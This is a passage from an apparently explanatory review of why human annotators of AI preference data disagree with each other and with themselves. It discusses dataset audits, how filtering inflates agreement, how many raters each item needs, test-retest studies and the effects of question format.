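| Refusals | One complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinated, degenerate or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, which could have meant describing what such a server is like, as one response did, or displaying a command prompt and waiting for input, as the other did. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, such as when a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and one response answered while the other refused.

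The datasets probably differ on refusals because their prompts differ. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2 draws mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The frequencies would therefore change with a different mix of requests.

Three researchers then independently classified 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers applied the list with moderate consistency, but they often differed on why a pair had divided annotators.

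They conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They attribute most disagreement to "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and argue that developers are wrong to treat dissenting labels as simple noise.

### Style differences and stable taste

The audit gives good grounds for rejecting the assumption that annotators who disagree with the majority have made an error. If neither answer about the necklace contains a mistake, a majority for the long one doesn't show that the minority got anything wrong. But the audit doesn't establish that the annotators have different tastes.

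The researchers assigned the causes by reading the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. A difference in length is easy to see, but it may not have affected a particular choice. Its frequency among divided pairs does not show that it caused disagreement either. If the responses also differed noticeably in length in 38% of the pairs on which MultiPref's annotators agreed, length would not distinguish divided pairs from the rest. Classifying a sample of agreed pairs in the same way would test this.

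If length mattered to both annotators, they could still have given the same label for different reasons. One may always like short answers, while the other may have chosen the short necklace answer because she had just read three long ones, and would choose the long answer tomorrow. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days favoured the same response only 68% of the time.

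Annotators may also disagree because their knowledge differs. According to *ResponseRank*, two of the four annotators for each MultiPref pair are experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two are ordinary crowd workers. An expert may dislike a simplified account of quantum mechanics because it leaves out something important, while a crowd worker likes it because it is easy to follow. An auditor could record this as a disagreement about complexity, even though the crowd worker might change her mind if she learned what was missing.

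HelpSteer2-Preference offers somewhat better evidence of people's reasons, because annotators had to justify each choice in writing. But an annotator may have thought of the justification after choosing, and it covers only one occasion. To show that an annotator has a stable taste for brevity, a researcher would need to give her many pairs, or the same pairs on different days, and find that she kept favouring the shorter response when its content was equally good.

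### Working conditions and care

Annotators' pay and instructions affect how carefully they can work. *RMB* paid students by the number of annotations they completed, so those who decided faster earned more per hour. *HREF* paid $16 an hour, which removes the incentive to rush. It also required annotators to have a degree and to judge at least nine of ten test pairs correctly. The responses in each pair were easy to tell apart, so the test could catch people who weren't paying attention but not those who would struggle with a close comparison.

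Unclear instructions lowered agreement in HelpSteer2. During collection, Wang et al. and their vendor, Scale AI, had to clarify whether coherence scores should depend on earlier turns, and how to score helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. As with the different readings of "helpful", some of the early disagreement may have arisen because annotators interpreted the instructions differently, not because they judged the response differently.

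Instructions can also change which response counts as better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could follow both instructions carefully and choose opposite responses to a dangerous request.

HelpSteer3-Preference did more to support careful judgement by having specialists judge the code and science questions and letting all annotators search the internet to check claims. Even so, annotators from its two vendors used the rating scale differently. Those at Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those at Translated, who judged the multilingual part, more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators to be more or less decisive, or that the multilingual prompts may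 have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

Vendors also watch for low agreement. In HelpSteer2, quality checks included removing the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This catches people who click at random, but it also gives everyone else a reason to guess what their colleagues will choose. An annotator who often notices errors that others miss could have their work removed too.

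### How filtering raises agreement

Developers commonly combine several labels by majority vote, which discards the size of the majority. A pair with a three-to-two vote becomes the same training example as a unanimous one. Many datasets also omit dissenting labels or whole comparisons.

HelpSteer2 began with three annotators per response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, and the developers kept the three scores that agreed most. They then removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer instructions probably account for part of the first increase, but the developers introduced them together with the filtering,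 so we cannot tell how much from these figures.

HelpSteer2-Preference isolates the effect, because Wang and colleagues calculated kappa on one set of labels as they filtered it:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw preferences | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels per pair, without pairs that still spread over more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

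The two steps that removed pairs took out 10% of the comparisons and then 22% of the rest, or about 30% in total. No annotator reviewed any response again between the top row and the bottom row. The developers describe removing outliers as an effective way to improve agreement, which is true by construction.

Keeping only the closest labels can produce high agreement even when annotators use no judgement. Suppose five annotators each choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three must choose the same response, so a developer who keeps the three closest labels will always keep three identical ones, and kappa rises from about 0 to 1. Real datasets have finer scales and often only three labels per pair, so the effect there is smaller.

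Filtering can also discard the best-informed label. In the warfarin example, suppose four annotators slightly prefer the fluent answer that recommends ibuprofen, and the fifth, a pharmacist, marks the answer with the warning as much better. Filtering keeps the three closest labels, which all favour the fluent answer, and drops the pharmacist's, so the pair enters the dataset with perfect agreement. With only three annotators, including the pharmacist, the spread would be too wide and the developer would drop the pair.

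There are reasonable grounds for filtering, since a dissenting label may come from a slip or a misread prompt, and training on many such labels would teach a reward model those mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit as a compromise, acknowledging that some differences come from subjectivity and individual preference. A kappa calculated after filtering helps check that the filter worked, but the kappa from before filtering is the relevant evidence of how well people agree on such responses, so developers should publish both.

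*Omni-Reward* removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, and does not make clear whether its reported alpha of 0.701 includes those samples. Benchmarks sometimes filter in the same way. *RMB* tested AI judges on a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three human annotators agreed, so the judges' scores on that set are little guide to how they perform on pairs people disagree about.

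### How many raters each item needs

With only three to five annotators per pair, developers could not measure precisely how divided opinion is, even if they kept every label. More annotators per pair would give a better estimate, but on a fixed budget developers could then afford fewer pairs.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, for evaluations that compare two AI models. They built a simulator from datasets in which several people had rated each item. It generates human ratings and the answers of two models, one of which it makes worse by a set amount. It then divides a budget between N items and K raters per item, and calculates whether the evaluation would detect the difference between the models at the usual significance threshold of p ≤ 0.05.

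*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes five datasets, none of which contains preferences between responses. One has 107,620 social media comments with toxicity labels. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two are sets of labels from questions about job-related tweets.

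The best split depended heavily on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is how often a model gives the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the raters' distribution. The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference and the best number of raters per item within that budget.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
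|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to account for disagreement, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty therefore call the customary one to five raters "often insufficient". But when the metric was accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. With 2,500 ratings of simulated toxicity data, comparing accuracy identified the better model 86% of the time when one rater rated each of 2,500 items, but only 56% of the time when 25 raters rated each of 100 items.

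Using so many raters per item also leaves very few items. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover about six conversations. That may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from one fitted distribution, but six real conversations would miss most of the topics on which a chatbot could fail. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their budget did not allow them to test their results on newly collected ratings.

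Related work also supports collecting more ratings per item, but it does not establish a universal minimum. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, across seven datasets, that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make better use of a fixed budget than collecting fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that significant results required larger budgets once differences between individual raters were taken into account. By contrast, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models to predict how people's labels are split, and found that three annotators per item gave 90% of the improvement on one measure on a larger version of DICES. The only labels there were safe and unsafe, which makes the split easier to learn. A choice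 between two responses also has only two possible labels if the developer ignores ties and strength of preference.

A developer collecting preference data can spend the budget on more pairs if they only need to know which response most people pick, but needs many more labels on each pair to tell whether 10% or 40% of people would object.

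## Asking the same annotator again

A 60/40 split between two responses can arise in two ways. Every annotator may be undecided and choose response A with probability 0.6 each time, or annotators may have settled views, with 60% always choosing A and 40% always choosing B. Two annotators agree 52% of the time in both cases. If they are undecided, they both choose A with probability 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.16. If their views are settled, these are the probabilities of picking two people who always choose A and two who always choose B.

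A researcher can tell the two groups apart by showing the same people the same pair again. Test-retest agreement, which is how often an annotator gives the same label to the same item on a later occasion, is 52% for the undecided group and 100% for the divided one.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that a particular annotator chooses A, which may vary from person to person. Then:

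test-retest agreement − agreement between people = 2 × Var(p)

Var(p) is the variance of p across annotators. It is zero if everyone is equally undecided. With two fixed camps of 60% and 40%, it is 0.24, which gives the gap of 48 points. If test-retest agreement were 76% on a pair with the same 60/40 split, the gap would be 24 points, so half of the disagreement between people would come from lasting differences and half from annotators changing their own answers.

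The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer does not depend on her first, and that her leaning has not changed between the two. Most of the work in designing a retest is making those assumptions reasonable.

### How to run a retest

The researcher first chooses which items to repeat, and needs a random sample to measure how stable the labels are across a whole dataset. Too many clear cases would make annotators look more consistent than they are, and too many close calls would make them look less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill.

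Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one annotator's consistency, however. An annotator who matches herself on 15 of 20 pairs could plausibly have a true self-agreement rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. Repeats are more useful when researchers pool them across many annotators to estimate the stability of the dataset.

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing an annotator at least 20 other items before repeating one, and repeating it in a separate session where possible. For research, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one to two weeks.

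The main reason to wait before repeating a pair is that annotators may remember their earlier answers. Suppose an annotator remembers 30% of the repeated pairs and gives the same answer to be consistent, but judges the rest afresh. If she is one of the undecided annotators, her test-retest agreement rises from 52% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.52, or about 66%, although her opinion is no more settled than before. Hiding her earlier answers and scattering the repeats among new items make this less likely, because she can't easily tell which pairs she has already judged.

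A longer wait gives the annotator more time to change her mind. She may learn something about the subject, read a relevant news story, or get better at the task. If her answer changes for one of these reasons, the researcher would be wrong to count the change as noise. Asking a third time helps to distinguish a change of mind from indecision. If she learned something between the first and second occasions, her third set of answers should match the second better than the first. If she is merely undecided, any two sets should match about equally well.

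The two responses should also swap places at random. Otherwise, an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response looks perfectly consistent. With random swaps, she matches herself half the time, as she would by tossing a coin.

Test-retest agreement can be corrected for chance in the same way as agreement between people, so 76% agreement on a choice between two responses gives a kappa of 0.52. Scores on a 100-point scale need a rule for what counts as the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Under that rule, someone who scored at random would be counted as consistent about 28% of the time.

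### Unstable answers in political surveys

Political scientists encountered this problem before reward models existed. Converse (1964) compared the answers that the same American voters gave to the same policy questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier and later answers correlated so weakly that many looked random. Converse took this as a sign that many respondents had no attitude to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that later researchers suggested such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes substantially.

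Critics such as Achen (1975) blamed the questions instead. Vague questions add a lot of random error to the answers, which lowers the correlation between two occasions even if nobody's attitude has changed. The observed correlation is roughly the correlation between the underlying attitudes multiplied by the reliability of the question. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore come from perfectly stable attitudes and a question with a reliability of 0.4, or from attitudes that correlate at only 0.5 and a question with a reliability of 0.8.

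One way to choose between these explanations is to ask several questions about the same issue and average the answers, which tends to cancel out the errors peculiar to each wording. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in 2008 and found that opinions were much more stable than answers to single questions had suggested. Their result weakens Converse's conclusion, at least for broad issues, but it doesn't make any single answer more dependable, and a preference label is usually a single answer.

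If an annotator would give a different label tomorrow, today's label is a weak signal, whether she has no view or the criterion was vague. A developer can fix only the vague criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two actual responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences, so Converse's results may not carry over to such comparisons.

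### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Concrete comparisons can produce much steadier answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

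Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three and opinions to be divided on the other three. They swapped the patients' left and right positions and changed the order of the listed features, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

In one of the difficult pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but had no elderly dependants and had waited three years. A was underweight and B was obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

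Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of repeats on which a participant chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picked either patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but random choices score higher on average because they don't always split evenly. A participant who tossed a coin would average about 62% over ten repeats and 59% over 20, the most repeats in Study Two.

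Stability also gives higher figures than test-retest agreement. A participant with 86% stability gives the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The group average is nearer 80%, because participants varied widely and some never changed their answers. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the published averages and spreads.

| Pairs in Study Two | Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Two people agree | One person agrees with herself |
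|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% | 98% to 99% | 98% to 99% |
| Difficult pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 53% | 79% |
| Difficult pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 50% | 80% |
| Difficult pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 60% | 82% |

On the second difficult pair, described above, people agreed with each other about half the time and repeated their own earlier choice about 80% of the time. Wavering would then account for roughly two fifths of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences for the rest. A developer needs more than one label per person to make this estimate.

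Annotators' true consistency may be lower than these figures. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only the participants who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. They also dropped every session with a failed attention check. People who give up or stop paying attention probably answer less consistently than those who remain, and their labels end up in ordinary datasets. In Study Two, participants also saw each repeated pair twice in one session, so some may have remembered their first answer.

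Stability was higher in Study One, between 89.7% and 95.3% on the three pairs that the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only one of those pairs divided people, and it had the lowest stability, at 89.7%.

### Why people changed their answers

Carelessness does not explain most of the changes. In Study Two, a confirmation window let participants go back and change each choice, but on the repeated pairs they did so less than 2% of the time. Excluding answers that took less than nine seconds didn't raise stability, which was 93.1% across all the repeated pairs and 92.1% among the slower answers.

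Participants were slower when they departed from their usual answer. On the second difficult pair, choices that matched a participant's usual one took 9.1 seconds on average, and choices that went against it took 13.7 seconds. The other two difficult pairs showed the same pattern. A developer trying to find the labels that people would repeat would therefore have trusted the wrong ones by treating slow answers as careful and quick answers as careless.

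The number of features participants had to compare did not explain much of the difference in stability between easy and difficult pairs. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the difficult pairs did, but participants were 99% stable on it.

The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then summed the weighted features to give each patient a priority score. On the difficult pairs, participants were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The true link is probably somewhat weaker, because the choices used to estimate the weights included the repeated pairs, so repeatedly switching on a pair would itself tend to bring the two patients' estimated scores closer together.

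A person who regards two patients as equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Boerstler and colleagues point out that her way of deciding could still be consistent. If the interface offered a tie, she could record her indifference. Without that option, her choices enter the reward model's training data as firm but opposite preferences.

Developers can't solve this by collecting only easy comparisons. When one patient has a stronger claim to a kidney on nearly every feature, people agree on who should get it, so their answers reveal little about how they trade years of life against years of waiting. Close comparisons reveal more about that tradeoff, but they are also the ones people answer least consistently when asked again.

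Boerstler and colleagues also looked for instability in the pairs that did not recur. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different participants agreed on 73.4%. A participant's judgements in one session therefore seemed only slightly closer to their own in another session than to another participant's.

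Much of that surprising result may come from the method. A session contains only 60 choices, which is little data for training a model. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who always applied the same rules, the models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The models compared between participants had more data, because each used a person's choices from all sessions. Agreement between sessions was lower for the real participants, at 79.6%, which is evidence that they changed how they decided, but the size of that change is better judged against 88.6% than against 100%.

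The kidney results agree reasonably well with an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In that study, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023). We can't tell from these results how stable annotators are when they compare model responses, which are longer than a list of five features and can differ in many more ways.

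### Retests on model responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people on model responses. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about the participant. Participants gave their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. The researchers counted a match if the participant favoured the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference differed.

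| First answer | Same response favoured three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These participants failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though they had unusually good reasons to hold real preferences. They were judging answers to their own questions, using information about their own lives, and were asked which answer they would prefer to receive. Screening had also selected pairs of answers that differed substantially.

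Mismatches included both reversals and cases where someone first called A slightly better and later called the two about the same. Across the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If people had chosen at random the second time but called ties that often, they would have matched an initial preference only about 41% of the time. People repeated even slight preferences more often than that, so those preferences carried some information.

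The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible and fits the kidney study, where people were least stable on the choices they found closest. But 75 comparisons are too few to establish it. A difference of 15 points would arise by chance about one time in six, and the uncertainty is larger still because all the comparisons came from the same ten people. The researchers relied on the difference when they kept only the strong preferences, 291 pairs, for their reward model. If larger samples confirm it, developers lose useful information whenever they reduce a rating to "chosen" and "rejected", because the strength of a preference helps predict whether the annotator would repeat it.

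The repeated items in PRISM are weaker evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for cases where one annotator had given different scores to the same content. They found 44 pairs of ratings with the same prompt, response and model but scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of how to bury a geocache at 89 once and 15 another time.

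Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted these cases into the four kinds of response described earlier:

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 points |

The 57% is a share of 44 inconsistent cases, not of all labels in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues did not report how many identical items received similar scores both times. If there were 100 such items, non-attitudes would make up about 17% of all repeated items, compared with about 2% if there were 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are.

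The 44 pairs are not fully independent either. The annotator who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 could alone account for three of them, since those scores are all at least 40 points apart.

The researchers classed all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight pairs about facts. They classed none of the 18 pairs about opinions, values or creative tasks that way. This is largely because their test for a non-attitude depended on the type of content.

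Some of these gaps have other possible explanations. A reply such as "You're welcome!" can deserve a high score after a helpful conversation and a low one after a frustrating one. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, response and model, but the earlier parts of the conversation may have differed. The repeats also arose during ordinary data collection rather than a planned retest, so nobody had set the interval between ratings or kept other conditions constant.

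### Two rates that do not fit together

The same study includes two much broader figures for PRISM. Of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same annotator, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But the median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4%, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that the typical annotator routinely gives conflicting scores.

A pooled rate can be far below the median annotator's rate if a few people contribute most of the data. Suppose one annotator supplied 600 pairs, 96 of them inconsistent, and 40 others each supplied one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair. The pooled rate of inconsistency would be 136 out of 680, or 20%, while the median annotator's rate would be 50%.

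That probably did not happen here. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold and find 54.9% of them inconsistent, close to the median. The 19.9% and the 56.4% appear to come from different sets of pairs, and the paper does not explain why one set is more than 60 times larger than the other.

Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves about the same response, because the researchers looked for similar prompts, and the responses to those prompts could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of these also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator may have thought one response was better than the other. The larger set probably has the same problem.

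Their analysis of a second dataset, PluriHarms, should similarly be grouped with experiments on wording, because its annotators rated differently worded prompts. The three-day retest is more direct evidence on model responses, although it is small.

### When practice changes the annotator

Researchers outside preference modelling have also studied how well annotators agree with themselves. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who recommend using such agreement to separate real differences of interpretation from noise. A dissenting label deserves more weight as a minority view if the dissenter would give it again. In a 2023 study of hate speech labelling, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators' agreement with themselves fell over time.

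Some of that decline could be due to learning. Markiewicz and colleagues had 25 annotators look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues about adolescents. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch.

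The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators kept only about 65% of their original labels on average. Krippendorff's alpha between an annotator's first and second labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. The experts were more self-consistent than the other annotators, at 0.51 compared with 0.39.

Several results suggest that the annotators were learning. They kept the label "liking" only 41% of the time and often replaced it with the more specific "labelling", which became 46% more common. Random changes would have gone in both directions about equally often. Annotators also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and were more certain of their answers. The experts' agreement with each other rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405.

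The evidence that the later labels were better is weaker. Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested how well it labelled others. It scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. But the same annotators had made the test labels, after the first round and a session that clarified the task. The late labels could match the test labels better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, even if those habits were wrong.

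Fatigue may also have contributed. The annotators' self-reported workload, including frustration, rose by about a fifth between the two rounds, and they rated their own performance lower. In interviews, most said they had become faster and more confident, but one found the later dialogues more ambiguous and took longer over them. A simple measure of test-retest agreement would not distinguish between these changes, and a developer who discarded annotators with low agreement might lose some who had learned the most.

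Familiarity with the categories doesn't guarantee stable labels, though. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert who had designed a labelling scheme applied it to three Sumerian myths, three times each, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Each time, the expert divided the myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29.

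In two of the myths, the expert often marked the start of a function one step earlier or later than in the first reading, so the expert saw much the same sequence of events but divided it differently. This is only an illustration from one reader and three old texts, but something similar could happen in preference labelling. An annotator might notice every time that response A is warmer and response B more complete, and still change her mind about which matters more.

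Distress may also cause drift. Annotators who judge violent or abusive material for weeks might come to prefer different kinds of reply than they did at the start. Researchers have proposed an audit to look for this, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but it has not yet produced any data.

A shift in annotators' judgement would be hard to detect without retests, because people who do the same work under the same conditions might all shift the same way. Suppose distress raised every annotator's probability of choosing the more cautious reply from 60% to 75%. Agreement between them would rise from 52% to about 63%, so the labels would look better while becoming less representative of what the same people thought at the start. Repeating some early items later could reveal the shift, but this would require a comparison group working on neutral material, because practice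 also changes people.

### Stable answers without much thought

Test-retest agreement limits how often an annotator's labels can match her considered judgement, just as agreement between annotators limits how accurate their labels can be. If she repeats 76% of her choices, at most 88% of her labels can match her considered judgement, but as few as 12% could.

An annotator can give the same unreflective answer every time because of a false belief that nobody has corrected. In the kidney study, a participant might have rejected the obese patient in every session because she was mistaken about how obesity affects transplants. Her stability would be 100%, and ten more sessions with the same five facts would not change her mind. Under proposals to give consistent annotators more weight, her choices would count for more than those of someone who found the case hard.

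A changed answer is not a sign of thoughtlessness either. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study took longest over the choices that went against their usual answer. Some of them may have been weighing the case more carefully that day, but we can't tell from response times alone.

Language models can label more consistently than people. In Shvets's study, three families of language models labelled the myths repeatedly in fresh sessions, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.85, well above the expert's. The comparison is uneven because the models' sessions were close together and the expert's were months apart. Shvets also cautions that stable structure is not evidence of understanding.

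The most consistent participant in the kidney study was simulated. It followed rules that gave the kidney to whichever patient had waited longer, and considered the other features only if the waiting times were equal. It would score 100% on every retest. It would also give the kidney to a patient who would gain no extra years of life, rather than to one who would gain 25, if the first had waited two years longer.

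## Experiments that change how the question is put

In a retest, an annotator sees the same pair and answers the same question, so the result can't show whether her answer depends on how the question is put. A researcher can test this by keeping the two responses fixed and changing something else, such as the wording of the question, the order of the responses, the rating scale or the screen layout. These changes add no information about the responses, so they shouldn't change a settled preference. If her answer does change, the label partly measures the procedure.

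Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. This is a *preference reversal*, in which one way of asking favours the first option and another way favours the second. *Framing* changes how the options are described instead of the type of answer requested. Ghafouri and colleagues, who trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman (1981), give the example that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the information is the same.

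People also change their answers when nothing about the question changes, so a good experiment needs a comparison group that repeats the original procedure. If annotators give the same answer 76% of the time when they repeat a comparison, but 60% when the format changes in between, the format accounts for 16 percentage points of the inconsistency. Without the comparison group, a researcher would see 40% of answers change and might attribute all of the change to the format. Several of the experiments on model responses lack this comparison.

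### Scores and direct choices

Annotators can score each response separately, or compare two and pick the better one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of label for 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs and could call the two responses equal. The researchers combined the labels of three workers per item and took the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one.

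| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues count the last two rows as inconsistent, which gives their figure of about 59%. Three quarters of that comes from pairs that were tied in one format but had a winner in the other. Someone who scores two responses 6 out of 7 and then picks the slightly better one in a direct comparison hasn't contradicted herself. Reversals make up 14.2% of all pairs, but about a third of the pairs on which both formats produced a winner.

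Some of the reversals must also come from the change of annotators, because nobody worked in both formats. Bansal and colleagues measured how often a fourth worker matched the combined verdict of three others when all four compared pairs directly. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator within one format. Verdicts that combine three people should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but 59% greatly overstates that effect.

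The study also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both responses together but still scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Both formats used the same scale, so seeing the responses side by side might explain the difference. But no group repeated the separate scoring, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of it.

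Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used the same annotators for both rating and comparison. They took 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Each person scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

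| Comparison | Same preference | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, separate scores | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, direct comparisons | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, across the two formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two formats produced a tie. People matched themselves across formats about as often as they matched a colleague who was also making direct comparisons, but they contradicted themselves outright less often than they contradicted the colleague. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one format. By kappa, this is true only after they remove the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. On the full data, people agreed with themselves across formats more than they agreed with each other.

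This study also lacks a repeat in the same format, so we can't attribute all of the 12% of outright contradictions to the change of format. People in the three-day retest described earlier changed many of their answers even though the question stayed the same.

Annotators disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. With only two annotators per item, however, chance strongly affects which items divide them, so two rounds of direct comparisons might also have produced different lists. A developer who removes contentious pairs should still be cautious, because which pairs she removes could depend on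 the format she used.

### Which format produces more agreement

Developers often prefer direct comparisons because they expect more agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no difference, but *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a large one. Annotators judged replies to people worried about vaccines. A good reply had to answer the worry by building on an opinion the person already held, such as strong support for the military. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to one of two formats. Agreement was 57.3% for direct comparisons and 44.2% for scores from 1 to 5.

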